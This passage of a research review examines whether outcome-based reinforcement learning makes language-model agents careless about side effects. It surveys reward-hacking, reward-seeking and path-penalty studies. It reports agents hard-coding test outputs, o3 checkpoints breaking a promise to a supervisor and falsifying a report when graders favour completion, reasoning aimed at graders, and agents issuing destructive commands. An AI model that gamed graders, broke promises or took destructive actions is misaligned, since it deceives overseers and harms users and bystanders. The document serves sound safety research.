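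It is unclear whether this carefulness would extend to bystanders. An agent that has learned to read before it acts might also read something that reveals a hazard, such as an opening comment that lists the programs using the configuration file. But it might equally learn to read only what it needs to get the next call right. LOOP's agent also had some reason to avoid side effects, because AppWorld's tests are meant to catch unrequested changes, although Abrich found gaps in them. CANOPY trains in the same environment and reached a higher score, but Pu and colleagues report nothing about documentation or assumptions.

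### Thoughts that correct answers carry along

Training also reinforces reasoning in a successful run that played no part in its success. An experiment in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, shows how much this can matter.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that came with a few test cases, one of them wrong. The only way to pass the wrong test is to write code that treats its input as a special case, which the researchers counted as a hack. To collect training data, they added an instruction to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, and the model hacked 28% of the time. They threw out every hack and kept 146 honest solutions along with the reasoning that led to them. They then trained the model on these solutions with the instruction removed from the prompts.

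Every final answer in the training data was honest, yet the trained model hacked more often than before training on new problems of the same kind. When the instruction stayed in the training prompts, hacking went down, as one would expect from training on honest answers.

The model's reasoning likely explains this. It mentioned the test cases in half of the 146 samples, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that one was wrong in 20%. In one sample, the task was to find the smallest of three numbers. The model noticed that a test expected the wrong answer, considered building in a workaround, and then wrote the correct function. Training on this sample reinforced both the correct function and the habit of considering a workaround.

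The researchers also trained other OpenAI models on the same data. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot before this training. In every model, removing the instruction led to more hacking than leaving it in. Models can sometimes pick up a trait from another model's output even when the text is unrelated to it, but this seems to happen mainly between copies of the same model. The effect on other models therefore suggests that the content of the reasoning mattered. Training on the answers without the reasoning would have tested this better, and several commenters asked for this test.

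The experiment shows that a thought can become more common, and change what the agent does, even though the grader accepted only answers that didn't follow it. So if an agent's successful runs often include a sentence about who else uses a file, training on them could strengthen that concern without any reward for it. But if successful runs rarely include such a sentence, training on them teaches the agent to work without the thought.

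However, the researchers used supervised training, which makes everything in its examples more likely. In reinforcement learning with a baseline, failed runs make what they contain less likely, so a thought that appears equally often in passing and failing runs becomes neither more nor less likely on average. The effect should therefore be weaker in ordinary outcome training, unless the developer trains only on successful runs. The researchers think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

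Alex Turner, who suggested the idea behind the experiment, sees the result as support for his view that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. One reader objected that this view combines two claims. The first, which is close to certain, is that training on a successful line of reasoning makes the agent write that reasoning more often. The second is that training strengthens the computation that originally produced the reasoning. This may not happen, because the update makes the same words more likely by whatever change to the parameters is easiest. So even an agent rewarded for searching might learn to search by rote before every edit, without getting better at recognizing when a file is dangerous to change.

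### Checks that help only bystanders

None of these experiments tests a check that matters only to bystanders, so they support step 4 only by analogy. The patient's answers, the user's tastes and the documentation all help the agent complete its own task, and the perfect-labels experiment is about cheating on tests.

*AppWorld-UL* (2026) offers slightly closer evidence. It extends AppWorld with 516 tasks in which the agent has to deal with the user along the way, because the request is incomplete or impossible or because the agent should ask for confirmation before it acts. The original AppWorld has no confirmation steps, so an agent that trains there never gains anything by asking first. The best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.7, completed 48.6% of the new tasks. One built on GPT-5.5 completed 41.8%, and 78.1% when the researchers supplied the missing knowledge in advance, so much of its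 difficulty lay in dealing with the user. But *AppWorld-UL* only evaluates agents after training, so its results can't show whether training weakened a habit of asking or whether the habit was never strong.

This would be fairly simple to test directly. Researchers could take a model that searches for other programs in, say, half of its runs and train two copies on tasks like the configuration example, with the same length limits. The first copy's grader would never run the neighbouring program, while the second's would also run that program's tests. At intervals, the researchers would count how often each copy searches and how often its reasoning mentions other programs. They would also ask each copy whether the edit could break anything, and check whether its activations still distinguish shared files from private ones.

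If the first copy kept searching about half the time, step 4 would be false for that model. If it stopped searching and stopped mentioning other programs, but still gave the right answer when asked, it would have become inattentive, as the argument predicts. If it kept writing that the neighbouring program would break but made the edit anyway, it would have learned from the reward to disregard side effects it had noticed.

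## Reward as the agent's goal or as the force that shaped it

An agent that breaks the neighbouring program may do so because it expects no penalty, or because training left it with a habit of editing immediately. The two agents can behave identically throughout training. But if somebody tells them that the grader now runs the neighbouring program too, the first agent has a reason to be careful, while the second may still edit immediately.

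The first agent is a *reward-seeker*, which chooses actions because it expects them to earn reward. The second acts on *shaped heuristics*, habits of action or thought that past reward strengthened, and does not aim to obtain reward. AI safety researchers disagree about which description fits agents trained by reinforcement learning, and the answer affects when an agent will be careless and what would make it careful.

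### Turner's case against reward as the goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reward is better described as the force that shaped an agent than as the agent's goal. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it earns a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. In the configuration example, such an agent would prefer a wrong setting with full marks to a correct setting with no marks. An agent can fit this definition without having any concept of reward.

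Turner thinks reinforcement learning is unlikely to produce agents that pursue reward. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts trash in a can. While the robot works, its network is mostly processing trash and cans, so each press strengthens habits such as grabbing trash that comes into view. Turner writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" in this way. The robot may later learn that the button changes its habits, but Turner sees no reason why it would pursue the button, because no update has ever strengthened that pursuit.

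Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce an agent that aims at reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet most people don't make that their aim in life. In the configuration task, a passing test accompanies reward in every successful run, so training equally favours wanting the reward, wanting the test to pass, and having a habit of making that edit.

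Some learning methods provably converge on the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner points out that the proofs assume the agent tries everything, which would soon destroy a real agent.

In the essay, Turner allowed that reward could become an agent's goal. He expected intelligent agents to have some weaker, secondary desires for reward. He also thought that training on a broad range of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, because such thoughts would be useful in all of them. He wrote that he had not yet tried to analyse what changes when the agent starts as a pretrained language model.

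In September 2023, Turner narrowed the essay's scope further with a note saying that it addresses model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly and don't use a learned model of the world to plan. GRPO, which is used to train many language-model agents, is one of these methods.

The other note, from November 2022, corrects the original claim that in policy gradient methods, reward reinforces the computations that came before it. Turner now says that this is untrue in general and that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations, though a sentence near the end of the essay still makes the old claim. The reader later made a similar point against his view of the perfect-labels experiment, arguing that if an agent searches out of concern for other programs' users, reward strengthens the searching but not necessarily the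 concern.

### Gaming the test and wanting the number

By 2025, language models were often cheating on coding tasks, for instance by writing the expected test outputs directly into their code. People asked Turner whether this proved him wrong, and he replied in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*. He argues that the term "reward hacking", as Amodei and colleagues used it in 2016, covers two behaviours:

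- *Reward optimization* is trying to raise the reward number for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function so that it always returns the maximum.
- *Specification gaming* is finding an unintended way to produce work that scores well, such as the hard-coded test outputs.

Turner says that nearly everything people have observed is specification gaming, whereas his essay was about reward optimization. He cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which Anthropic tried to lead Claude in stages towards editing its own reward function. Claude did so in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials. This result is evidence only about tampering, and Turner concedes that he knows of no experiment on agents that choose actions because they maximize reward but leave the reward mechanism alone. Reading a model's reasoning doesn't settle whether it is such an agent either, since "to get higher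 reward" may just be a loose way of writing "to do well".

Turner also retracts one of his arguments from 2022. He had reasoned that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in training to become an agent's main goal, and that an agent wouldn't know about reward that early. But a language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward can occur in its first runs, and training can strengthen them. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did, partly for this reason and partly because models may have picked up the stereotype that smart AIs pursue reward.

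He still predicts that reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer by itself. He says a published result would prove him wrong if standard training, with no instruction to maximize reward, produced a system that chose reward without task completion more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and also tried to influence the reward signal itself. In a second prediction, he adds the condition that the behaviour must not depend on what the system had read about misbehaving AIs.

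An agent could fall far short of this demanding standard and still be dangerous to bystanders. One reader of the follow-up notes that a deployed agent will usually have no reward signal to overwrite. An agent that predicts what the grader will check and attends only to that will break the neighbouring program, whether or not it would tamper with the grader if it could.

A broader definition is more useful here. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a scoring program in training, an evaluation, or a monitor that watches the agent in use. Unlike Turner's definition, this one requires the agent to have some representation of the grader, but the agent doesn't have to prefer reward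 over the task.

### Agents that plan for reward

Critics of the essay object that it leaves out the agents people should worry about most, those that search for the actions with the highest predicted reward. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, searches through possible moves and chooses those with the best predicted result. Programs of this type became known for giving up pieces or territory when they were ahead, because their reward depended only on winning and not on the margin of victory. Similarly, the robot in the 2016 example breaks the vase because its reward does not depend on whether the vase survives.

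Turner disputes that AlphaZero's goal is the reward signal. He thinks the whole system, a search guided by a network trained on past games, may instead pursue something that went along with reward, such as winning. His critics reply that enough searching corrects the network's errors, so the behaviour converges on whatever earns the most reward. The dispute matters little for side effects, because a program will sacrifice the same pieces whether its goal is winning or the reward for winning.

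Training without planning can also produce an agent that tracks reward. Suppose an agent must choose between two levers and only the left one gives a reward. A simple network with no memory learns to pull the left lever, and keeps pulling it if someone swaps the levers after training has ended. A second network can see its past rewards and is trained by the same method, but with the levers swapped from time to time. After a swap, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches, with no further training. The same method that taught the first network a fixed habit taught the second to work out from past rewards which lever to pull.

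Coding agents fall in between. They rarely see their reward during a run, but they often see test results, which predict it well. An agent like the second network might ignore the neighbouring program for months, then start protecting it as soon as that program's tests appeared in the results. The lever example shows that such an agent is possible, but not that language-model training produces one.

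Another reply to Turner is that even if no single update makes an agent want reward, the people who design training methods want high scores and keep the methods that achieve them. They also care about computing costs and how many tasks a method works on, so they select for high scores less strictly than a training program does. But like the training program, they don't select against side effects that the scores miss. A researcher who compares two methods by their scores on a benchmark that misses duplicate payment requests has no reason to prefer the one whose agents don't send any.

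### Which motives training keeps

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's *behavioral selection model* (December 2025) treats both views as hypotheses about what training selects. It considers the patterns of thought that might drive an agent and asks which of them lead to actions that cause training to keep that same pattern. Several very different patterns do well:

- *Fitness-seekers* want reward, or something closely connected to it, such as being the version that gets deployed.
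- *Schemers* have some other long-term goal and score well so that they will have influence later.
- *Kludges* are collections of narrower aims that happened to score well on the training tasks, such as making tests pass or pleasing the user.

At their best, all of these produce the same behaviour in training, so a developer can't tell from the training record which one they have. They behave differently in deployment. According to a later clarification, the model leaves out some important influences. For example, an agent may reflect on its own aims and revise them, and deployed agents may influence each other's aims.

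Although its summary doesn't state this, the model implies that if caring about the neighbouring program doesn't reduce an agent's reward, selection won't favour either agents that care or agents that don't. A fitness-seeker, a schemer or a kludge could each have this concern or lack it, depending largely on the starting model. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* makes the general point that the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it tries first, and that reward doesn't fully determine the thinking behind an action.

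When motives affect the score, training favors some over others. *Physics of RL* presents a small mathematical model of this, in which the agent either reasons about reward or relies on task-specific habits in each run. The agent gets better at whichever approach it uses more, and what it learns on one task partly carries over to others. On a single task, reasoning about reward prevails if it starts with a higher score and the habits don't catch up too quickly, or if it improves fast enough to overtake them.

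In this model, more varied training makes reasoning about reward more likely to displace the habits, as long as the reasoning gives some advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the habits do. Asking "what will the grader check?" helps in almost any task, while a trick for editing configuration files helps only with those files. With enough different tasks, reasoning about reward takes over even if it was very rare at the start. The rarer it was, the more variety this takes, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

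If this is right, training an agent on thousands of varied tasks may not teach it to look before it edits. If the graders on those tasks don't detect side effects, the agent may instead learn to work out what each grader checks. But the model is untested, and it unrealistically assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help an agent that reasons about reward. One reader also points out that arithmetic carries over between tasks even though it has nothing to do with reward. The same could be true of looking before editing, if looking helps often enough.

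Thinking about the grader also uses tokens, so a length penalty would discourage it, just as it discourages safety checks. *Physics of RL* sets length penalties aside.

### The update ignores motives

A check that doesn't affect the score gets no update on average, whatever the agent's reason for making it, because the training program uses only what the agent did and what it scored. One agent may search because it suspects that the grader runs other programs, and another may search out of habit. If searching doesn't change either agent's pass rate, the expected update is zero for both.

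The agent's motive can still affect whether a check changes its score. If both agents find that the neighbouring program needs the old setting, the reward-seeker, which suspects that the grader is thorough, leaves the setting alone and so often fails the only test the grader runs. Its pass rate after a search falls, and training pushes it away from both searching and its mistaken suspicion. The agent that searches from habit and makes the edit anyway loses no reward. Training therefore gradually teaches the reward-seeker that the grader doesn't check neighbouring programs, but only because acting on the suspicion lowers its score. If caution didn't lower its score, the reward-seeker could keep the false belief and the careful behaviour indefinitely.

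The same formula can be applied to the motive. Let *r* be the share of runs in which the agent reasons about the grader. The expected change in the logit of that choice is

*r*(1 − *r*)(*S*_grader − *S*_other)

where *S*_grader is the pass rate with such reasoning and *S*_other the pass rate without it. In the configuration task the hasty edit passes whether or not the agent thinks about grading first, so if that thinking changes nothing else, this is zero as well. A task that any motive can solve equally well tells the training program nothing about motives.

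So steps 1 to 3 of the argument don't depend on the dispute about reward, but the dispute does affect how we should expect the agent to behave in a situation that differs from training.

### Three agents and one configuration file

A reward-seeker's care depends on what it expects the grader to notice. Let *q* be the probability that, in its view, the grader also runs the neighbouring program. Suppose a hasty edit breaks that program in 20% of runs, and a grader that ran it would fail those runs. Without a search, the agent then expects to pass at a rate of

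0.80 × (1 − 0.20*q*)

With a search, the agent passes 78% of the time, because searching sometimes uses up steps it needed. This assumes that once the agent knows about the breakage, it can avoid it without further lowering its chance of passing. Searching is worthwhile if the pass rate without a search is below 78%, which happens when *q* is above 0.125. An agent will therefore search if it puts the chance of being caught at 20%, but not if it puts it at 5%. The calculation doesn't include how much the breakage would harm the people who use the neighbouring program.

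Such an agent could be very careful in a safety evaluation, where the setting suggests that someone is watching for damage, and careless on a customer's server. If it has no grader or monitor to think about, its behaviour is hard to predict. Højmark and colleagues say that the approval it was tracking is then undefined.

A reward-seeking agent may knowingly disregard a side effect, for example by writing that the tests won't catch the breakage and going ahead. It can also look inattentive, because looking for hazards takes steps and an agent that expects no reward for finding one has no reason to look. An agent's failure to mention the neighbouring program is therefore not evidence against reward-seeking.

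An agent that runs on heuristics shaped by reward will do in a new environment what worked in training. Suppose all its training tasks ran in isolated copies of a computer, where no other program used the files. Editing a file immediately was harmless there, and the agent will do the same on a shared server. Its beliefs about grading make little difference. A reminder that other programs read the file may be enough to make it careful again, if it still knows what this implies and has only stopped thinking of it in time. Good habits carry over too. LOOP's agent, which learned to read documentation before acting, would presumably keep doing so when its work isn't graded.

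One reader of Turner's follow-up describes a third possibility. This reader thinks that models such as OpenAI's o3 come closer to wanting to "solve the task", and will do strange things that training never specifically rewarded if these fit the model's idea of a solution. In this reader's view, the model's idea of "the task" is closer to what earns reward than to what people intended, since it can include tampering with test code. Such an agent is neither pursuing reward nor just repeating behaviour that was rewarded before. It may still treat the neighbouring program as irrelevant, because keeping that program working isn't part of getting the test to pass. Reminding the agent of the hazard doesn't give it a motive to avoid it, but asking it to fix the test *and* keep the other programs working might supply that motive as well as the information.

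Suppose a developer adds one sentence to the request and counts how often the agent then searches for other programs. The three descriptions lead to different predictions.

| Added sentence | Reward-seeker | Shaped heuristics | Wants the task done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other programs read this file. | Little change, unless it takes this as a hint about grading | Searches more | Little change |
| Other programs read this file, and the grader runs them. | Searches much more | Searches more | Searches more if it counts this as part of the task |
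| Other programs read this file, but nobody will check them. | Searches no more, perhaps less | Searches more | Little change |
| Keep the other programs working. | Searches more if it expects a check | Searches more | Searches more |

The third sentence best distinguishes a reward-seeker from an agent with careless habits. It both reminds the agent of the hazard and removes the prospect of a penalty, so the two should respond differently. The first sentence alone is a poor test, because an agent that improves after a reminder may have remembered the neighbours or may have concluded that someone cares about them.

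These are pure types, and a real agent is probably a mixture of them. It may have a habit of reading files before editing, a strong drive to make tests pass, and some tendency to think about graders when the work resembles its training tasks. This is why Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

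A capable model may suspect that sentences in a prompt are there to test its motives, which makes them less reliable as a test. Højmark and colleagues found runs in which a model treated a stated grader preference as a trap and sided with the developer, apparently because it thought the real graders wanted this. A model's written reasoning is also an incomplete guide to its motives. On tasks designed to bring out reward-seeking, two training checkpoints of o3 reasoned openly about the grader in 30–32% of runs but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%, so they took some of those actions without any such reasoning.

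Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed the model's beliefs through further training. They generated thousands of fake memos, news articles, textbooks and other documents describing a world where OpenAI's graders reward a certain coding style. Training on such documents tends to make a model treat their claims as facts. The documents never show an AI following the graders' preference, so the model can't simply copy the behaviour from them.

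At first this didn't isolate reward-seeking. A model that had learned that graders like a certain style often inferred that users or OpenAI's leadership must like it too, so adopting the style could have been an attempt to please them. The researchers solved this by setting the grader against another party. One copy of the model learned that graders want list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users want ordinary loops. Another copy learned the reverse. The measure is

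(rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users don't) − (rate when users want them and the grader doesn't)

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. To validate the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, another to please the user and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. The measure mostly distinguished the three models. In one test, the gap between grader and user was 81 percentage points for the model trained to please graders. But the model trained to please users also leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

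They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of o3 without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour over each other party grew during training. The gaps between the other parties changed little, so the model wasn't just becoming more responsive to documents in general. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

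In a second experiment with higher stakes, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but the coding task was impossible without it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and leadership that demands honesty. The other set swapped these two priorities.

| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise if the grader wants completion | Breaks the promise if the grader wants honesty |
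|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The 87% is less informative than it looks because the late checkpoint broke its promise at about that rate before it had read any of the documents, and an agent that only wanted the task done would do the same. The 9% is harder to explain that way. In that condition, the leadership wanted the task finished and finishing it still required the tool, yet the model mostly kept its promise. An agent that cared only about the task, or had a fixed habit of finishing tasks, would have broken the promise in both conditions. The researchers found a similar pattern in a test where the model could succeed only by falsifying a report.

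In one run chosen as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats broken promises as a serious failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, which would fail if it kept the promise, so it should make the promise and break it. The same reasoning would quickly lead an agent to disregard the neighbouring program.

Training that rewards cheating also widened the average gap in favour of the grader on comprehensions and loops. The gap rose from 33 percentage points to 86 when gpt-oss-120b, an open model, was trained to cheat on tests, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

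These results count against the view that trained agents are only heuristics shaped by training, because habits with no connection to a grader wouldn't change in response to documents about what graders like. The results fit Turner's revised position better than his original one, since a model that already knows what a grader is can learn to think about it. They still don't prove his prediction wrong. The late checkpoint mostly gave up the finished task when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, but the researchers showed this in only two tests, and neither involved an attempt to influence the reward signal itself. The method also can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect some other goal.

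The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so they may be a poor guide to released models. It is also hard to rule out that they behaved unusually after reading the documents. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, one of the researchers expects that fake documents may stop working on more capable models, which will spot the false claims more easily. A reader there quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing a model's internal awareness of grading mainly changed superficial habits of style and presentation. This suggests that a model can think about graders a lot without those thoughts governing everything it does.

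### The same test for side effects

Højmark and colleagues measured coding style and honesty, not side effects, but their method would suit the configuration example well. One copy of a model would read documents saying that graders run every program that shares an edited file and that users only want a quick fix. The other copy would read that graders check only the requested test and that users want their other programs protected. Both would then get ordinary configuration tasks that mention neither grading nor the other programs.

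If the first copy searched for other programs more often, the model's care would depend on the grader. If the second copy did, the model would be trying to serve its users. Equal rates would fit either shaped heuristics or an agent whose only goal is to finish the task. The test for broken promises used about 300 runs per condition. With that many runs, a difference of about eight percentage points between the two copies would be at least two standard errors from zero.

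A third copy could help to interpret equal rates. It would be given only text about how shared configuration files work and what breaks when someone edits them carelessly, with nothing about what anyone wants. If it searched more than the original model, the original had probably overlooked the hazard. If it wrote more about neighbouring programs but broke just as many, both models lacked a reason to avoid breaking them.

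Researchers could repeat this experiment at several points in a training run whose grader doesn't check for side effects. If searching became rarer at the same pace in both of the first two copies, training would be weakening a habit, and tasks with shared files and a grader that runs them could rebuild it. If searching became rarer only in the copy that thinks graders check nothing else, the agent would have kept the ability to be careful and learned when care earns reward. Adding the neighbouring program to the grader would then improve the agent's scores in training, but it might protect other people's programs only where the agent expected someone to check.

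## Training experiments that penalize side effects

If an outcome reward gives a careless edit full marks, a developer can subtract marks for the carelessness itself. A *path penalty* is a negative reward attached to a particular bad action, whatever the result of the run. Suppose the training program subtracts λ whenever the agent changes the shared configuration file without first searching for other programs that read it. The expected gradient for the search becomes

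***p*(1 − *p*)(*S*_check − *S*_skip + λ)**

If searching doesn't affect the test result, any penalty λ above zero favours searching. If searching lowers the success rate by two percentage points, λ must exceed 0.02, and if it lowers the rate by 30 points, λ must exceed 0.30.

Li and Shi tried this on language-model agents. They trained some on the outcome alone and others on the outcome plus a path penalty.

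### Learning from groups where every run passes

GRPO learns from a group only if its runs earn different rewards. Li and Shi write the reward as *R* = *O* + βΦ, where *O* is the outcome reward, Φ is a score for the path the agent took, and β is the weight of that score. Within a group, the variance of the reward is

Var(*R*) = Var(*O*) + β² Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(*O*, Φ)

When every run passes or every run fails, the outcome doesn't vary, so the first and last terms are zero and the model can learn only from the path score.

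In the earlier group of eight passing runs, four included the search and four did not. If Φ is −1 for a careless edit and 0 otherwise, with β = 0.2, the careful runs earn 1 and the careless ones earn 0.8. Their advantages are then +0.1 and −0.1, so θ rises by 4 × 0.1/8 = 0.05. But if all eight runs are careless, Φ is the same for every run, like the outcome reward, and the penalty has no effect.

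The variance also doesn't show which behavior the update will favor. In the earlier group, where two of four careful runs passed and all four careless runs did, a penalty of 0.5 exactly cancels the careless runs' advantage. The rewards still vary, but the update doesn't change how often the agent searches.

In Li and Shi's method, a program compares each action with a set of hand-written rules. If the action breaks one, the penalty applies only to that action's tokens. The agent also earns credit for doing what a rule requires. The training program scales the outcome and path scores separately before combining them, so the λ thresholds above apply only roughly here.

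### What the penalty changed

The main experiments used small simulated tasks in system administration and customer service. The rules required agents to verify a precondition before acting, to read data before changing it, and not to repeat a request that had just been refused. According to Li and Shi, breaking these rules doesn't determine whether the task succeeds. On new instances of the tasks, agents trained on the outcome alone completed the work but broke a rule in nearly every run. Agents trained with the full method broke a rule in almost no runs, and their success rate stayed high. They took about as many actions as before, and the result held for models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

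Li and Shi also used TerminalBench, where an agent types real commands into an isolated copy of a computer. They penalized destructive commands, such as deleting a whole directory or dropping a database. These are the averages and standard deviations over five training runs of a model with 4 billion parameters.

| | Outcome reward only | Outcome reward plus penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 0.122 ± 0.076 | 0.097 ± 0.060 |
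| Violations per run | 3.71 ± 0.52 | 0.66 ± 0.63 |
| Productive actions per run | about 4 | about 13 |

The agents trained on the outcome alone issued nearly one destructive command for every productive one, while those trained with the penalty issued about one for every 20 productive commands. The penalized agents didn't achieve this by doing less.

The evidence that the penalty did not reduce task success is much weaker. The standard error of the difference in success rates is about 0.043, so the results are consistent with anything from a gain of six percentage points to a loss of 11, which would wipe out almost all of the outcome-only agents' successes. Li and Shi acknowledge that they still need to test the method on a model that usually succeeds. Such low success rates also make it hard to tell whether the destructive commands had no effect on scores or caused some runs to fail.

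There are other reasons for caution. Li works at Pine AI, a company that builds agents of this kind. A coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 ran the experiments and wrote the paper, while the two researchers directed and reviewed its work by voice. The paper is also inconsistent about how many repeated training runs support its main result, giving three in one place and five in another. To their credit, Li and Shi report that they dropped a claim of an impressive speed-up after the result reversed when they repeated an early trial.

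### The inaction trap

If an agent receives penalties but no outcome reward, its highest possible total is zero, which it can get by doing nothing. Li and Shi call this the *inaction trap*. They demonstrated it with a 30-billion-parameter model that wrote mathematical proofs for a program to check. When the only signal was a penalty for steps that produced an error, success fell to roughly zero in all three training runs. Adding credit for progress prevented this in one of three runs. With three signals that had no penalty, the model kept solving problems in every run.

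They offer four design rules for avoiding the trap:

1. Penalize an action that a program can recognise, never a lack of progress, because an agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps. In the configuration example, the penalty belongs on an edit made without a search. A run with no search and no edit should cost nothing.
2. Keep the outcome reward, so that the agent still has a reason to finish the task.
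3. Give credit for the right action as well as a penalty for the wrong one.
4. Make sure the agent sometimes takes the right action during training, using a few scripted demonstrations if necessary, and choose a target it can't fake.

Li and Shi also tested partial versions of the method. Agents trained with the penalty but without the credit and the demonstrations didn't reliably both complete the tasks and follow the rules. The near-perfect results therefore came from the full method, and the penalty alone might have achieved much less.

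The demonstrations matter because reward can't strengthen a behaviour the agent never tries. In one task, the agent had to read an access-control file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the write silently did nothing. The untrained model never read the access-control file, even when its prompt stated the rule. Every method that relied on reward alone had zero success, while a single demonstration during training was enough for perfect success on new tasks. The task required this check, so an outcome reward would have strongly favoured it if the agent had ever tried it.

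Results were less encouraging on a set of airline customer-service tasks. When Li and Shi applied general rules that had no bearing on the reward, such as "confirm before calling", the agent soon stopped making the risky calls at all. Rules drawn from the airline's own policy, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, didn't cause this collapse, but agents trained with them did no better than agents trained on the outcome alone. The collapse is some evidence against the claim that penalties reliably teach rules that don't affect the reward.

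Fixed rules also can't express what a particular user wants, so Li and Shi tried letting the model judge its own actions. In a customer-service test with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the judge caught every violation and raised few false alarms, yet training on its verdicts left about 0.94 violations per run and no successes. Training with the rule-checking program left 0.38 violations per run and average success of 0.33. Even that success figure is shaky, because a mean of 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.47 over three training runs is what would result if one run succeeded completely and two failed.

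### Did outcome training create the violations?

Outcome-only agents broke rules in nearly every run, but Li and Shi don't report the same model's violation rate before training. Without that rate, readers can't tell whether training made the agents careless or failed to correct carelessness they already had.

Their results suggest that many of those 3.71 violations may be habits the model had before training. They describe the penalty as raising the share of violation-free runs "from near zero", which implies that the agents rarely followed the rules at the start. In a separate experiment on software repair, an 8-billion-parameter model solved essentially none of the problems. The outcome reward produces no update when every run in a group fails, so the model took about 1.5 productive actions per run throughout training. On TerminalBench too, at a success rate of 12%, more than a third of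 groups of eight runs would contain no success even if every task were equally hard.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* provides the kind of starting rate that is missing here, for a released 4-billion-parameter model from the same Qwen3 family, tested on 498 office tasks without further training. The model made 94 irreversible calls, such as sending an email or deleting an event, without asking the user first, and it changed unrelated data in 10% of the tasks. The tasks and rules differ from Li and Shi's, so the rates aren't comparable, but small models can clearly behave carelessly without extra outcome training.

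This is good evidence for steps 1 to 3 of the argument, since the outcome reward did little to remove violations that a penalty removed. It doesn't support the stronger claim that outcome training weakens a careful habit. To test that claim, Li and Shi could take a model that has learned the rules through their penalty, continue training it on the outcome alone, and measure how quickly the violations return.

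### Warnings without a weight update

In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) used information about damage without changing the model's parameters, by having the model revise its own written instructions. His method, EPO-Safe, lets a model attempt a task several times, then shows it what it did, the reward it earned, and a one-bit warning that marks each dangerous step without explaining the danger. The model then writes a short list of rules for its next attempts.

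In one small grid world, a box blocks the way to a goal. Pushing it straight ahead jams it permanently in a corner, which earns a visible reward of 45 but only 35 on a hidden score that counts the damage. A slightly longer route earns 43 on both. After three rounds of three attempts, Gemini 3 Flash took the longer route in all three repetitions of the experiment, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in two of three. Sonnet had identified pushing the box from the north as dangerous and from the west as safe. In a database version of the problem, both models learned to avoid replacing the whole structure at once, which earns two extra points but destroys data.

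Agents in a comparison group revised their instructions using only the visible reward. In most repetitions, these agents jammed the box in all three final attempts, and in the database task they took the destructive shortcut every time. Models that never revised their instructions did almost the same, so reflecting on the reward changed these side effects very little.

Gallego goes further and claims that reflecting on reward alone makes agents less safe. His clearest case is a boat race in which Sonnet started with the safe strategy and typically ended up going round the wrong way. But in two office-style tasks, the reward-only agents became safer than agents with fixed instructions. In one, an auditor was present half the time and penalized shortcuts. In the other, a faulty coding plugin usually ruined the task. The auditor and the plugin both sometimes lowered the visible reward, so an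 agent could learn about them from it.

The comparison is also flawed because the reward-only agents read the line "No safety warnings" after every attempt, even if they had just caused damage. An outcome reward gives no information about side effects, but this line gave the agents false reassurance, which could have made them more confident in a harmful strategy. A fairer comparison would leave the line out.

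One-bit warnings still require a monitor that recognises damage. Gallego argues that recognising damage is easier than writing rules, because a person can see that something went wrong without knowing how to prevent it. That is plausible for the configuration example, where an alert that the neighbouring program has crashed would be enough. The warnings also need to be fairly accurate. When 10% of harmless steps triggered a false warning, Sonnet's hidden score in the box world fell back to 35, the score for jamming the box.

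### Caution tied to particular tools

*Small agents should know what their tools do* first trained models, without penalties or warnings, to imitate about 15,000 examples from public collections of tool use and 6,000 correct runs in a simulated office with 18 tools. Each tool is labeled *read* if it changes nothing, *write* if it makes a change that someone can correct later, or *destructive* if it does something irreversible, such as deleting data, paying money or contacting people. A program replays each run and checks three rules: the agent must get the user's confirmation before a destructive call, must not repeat a write if doing so would duplicate something, and must read data before changing it.

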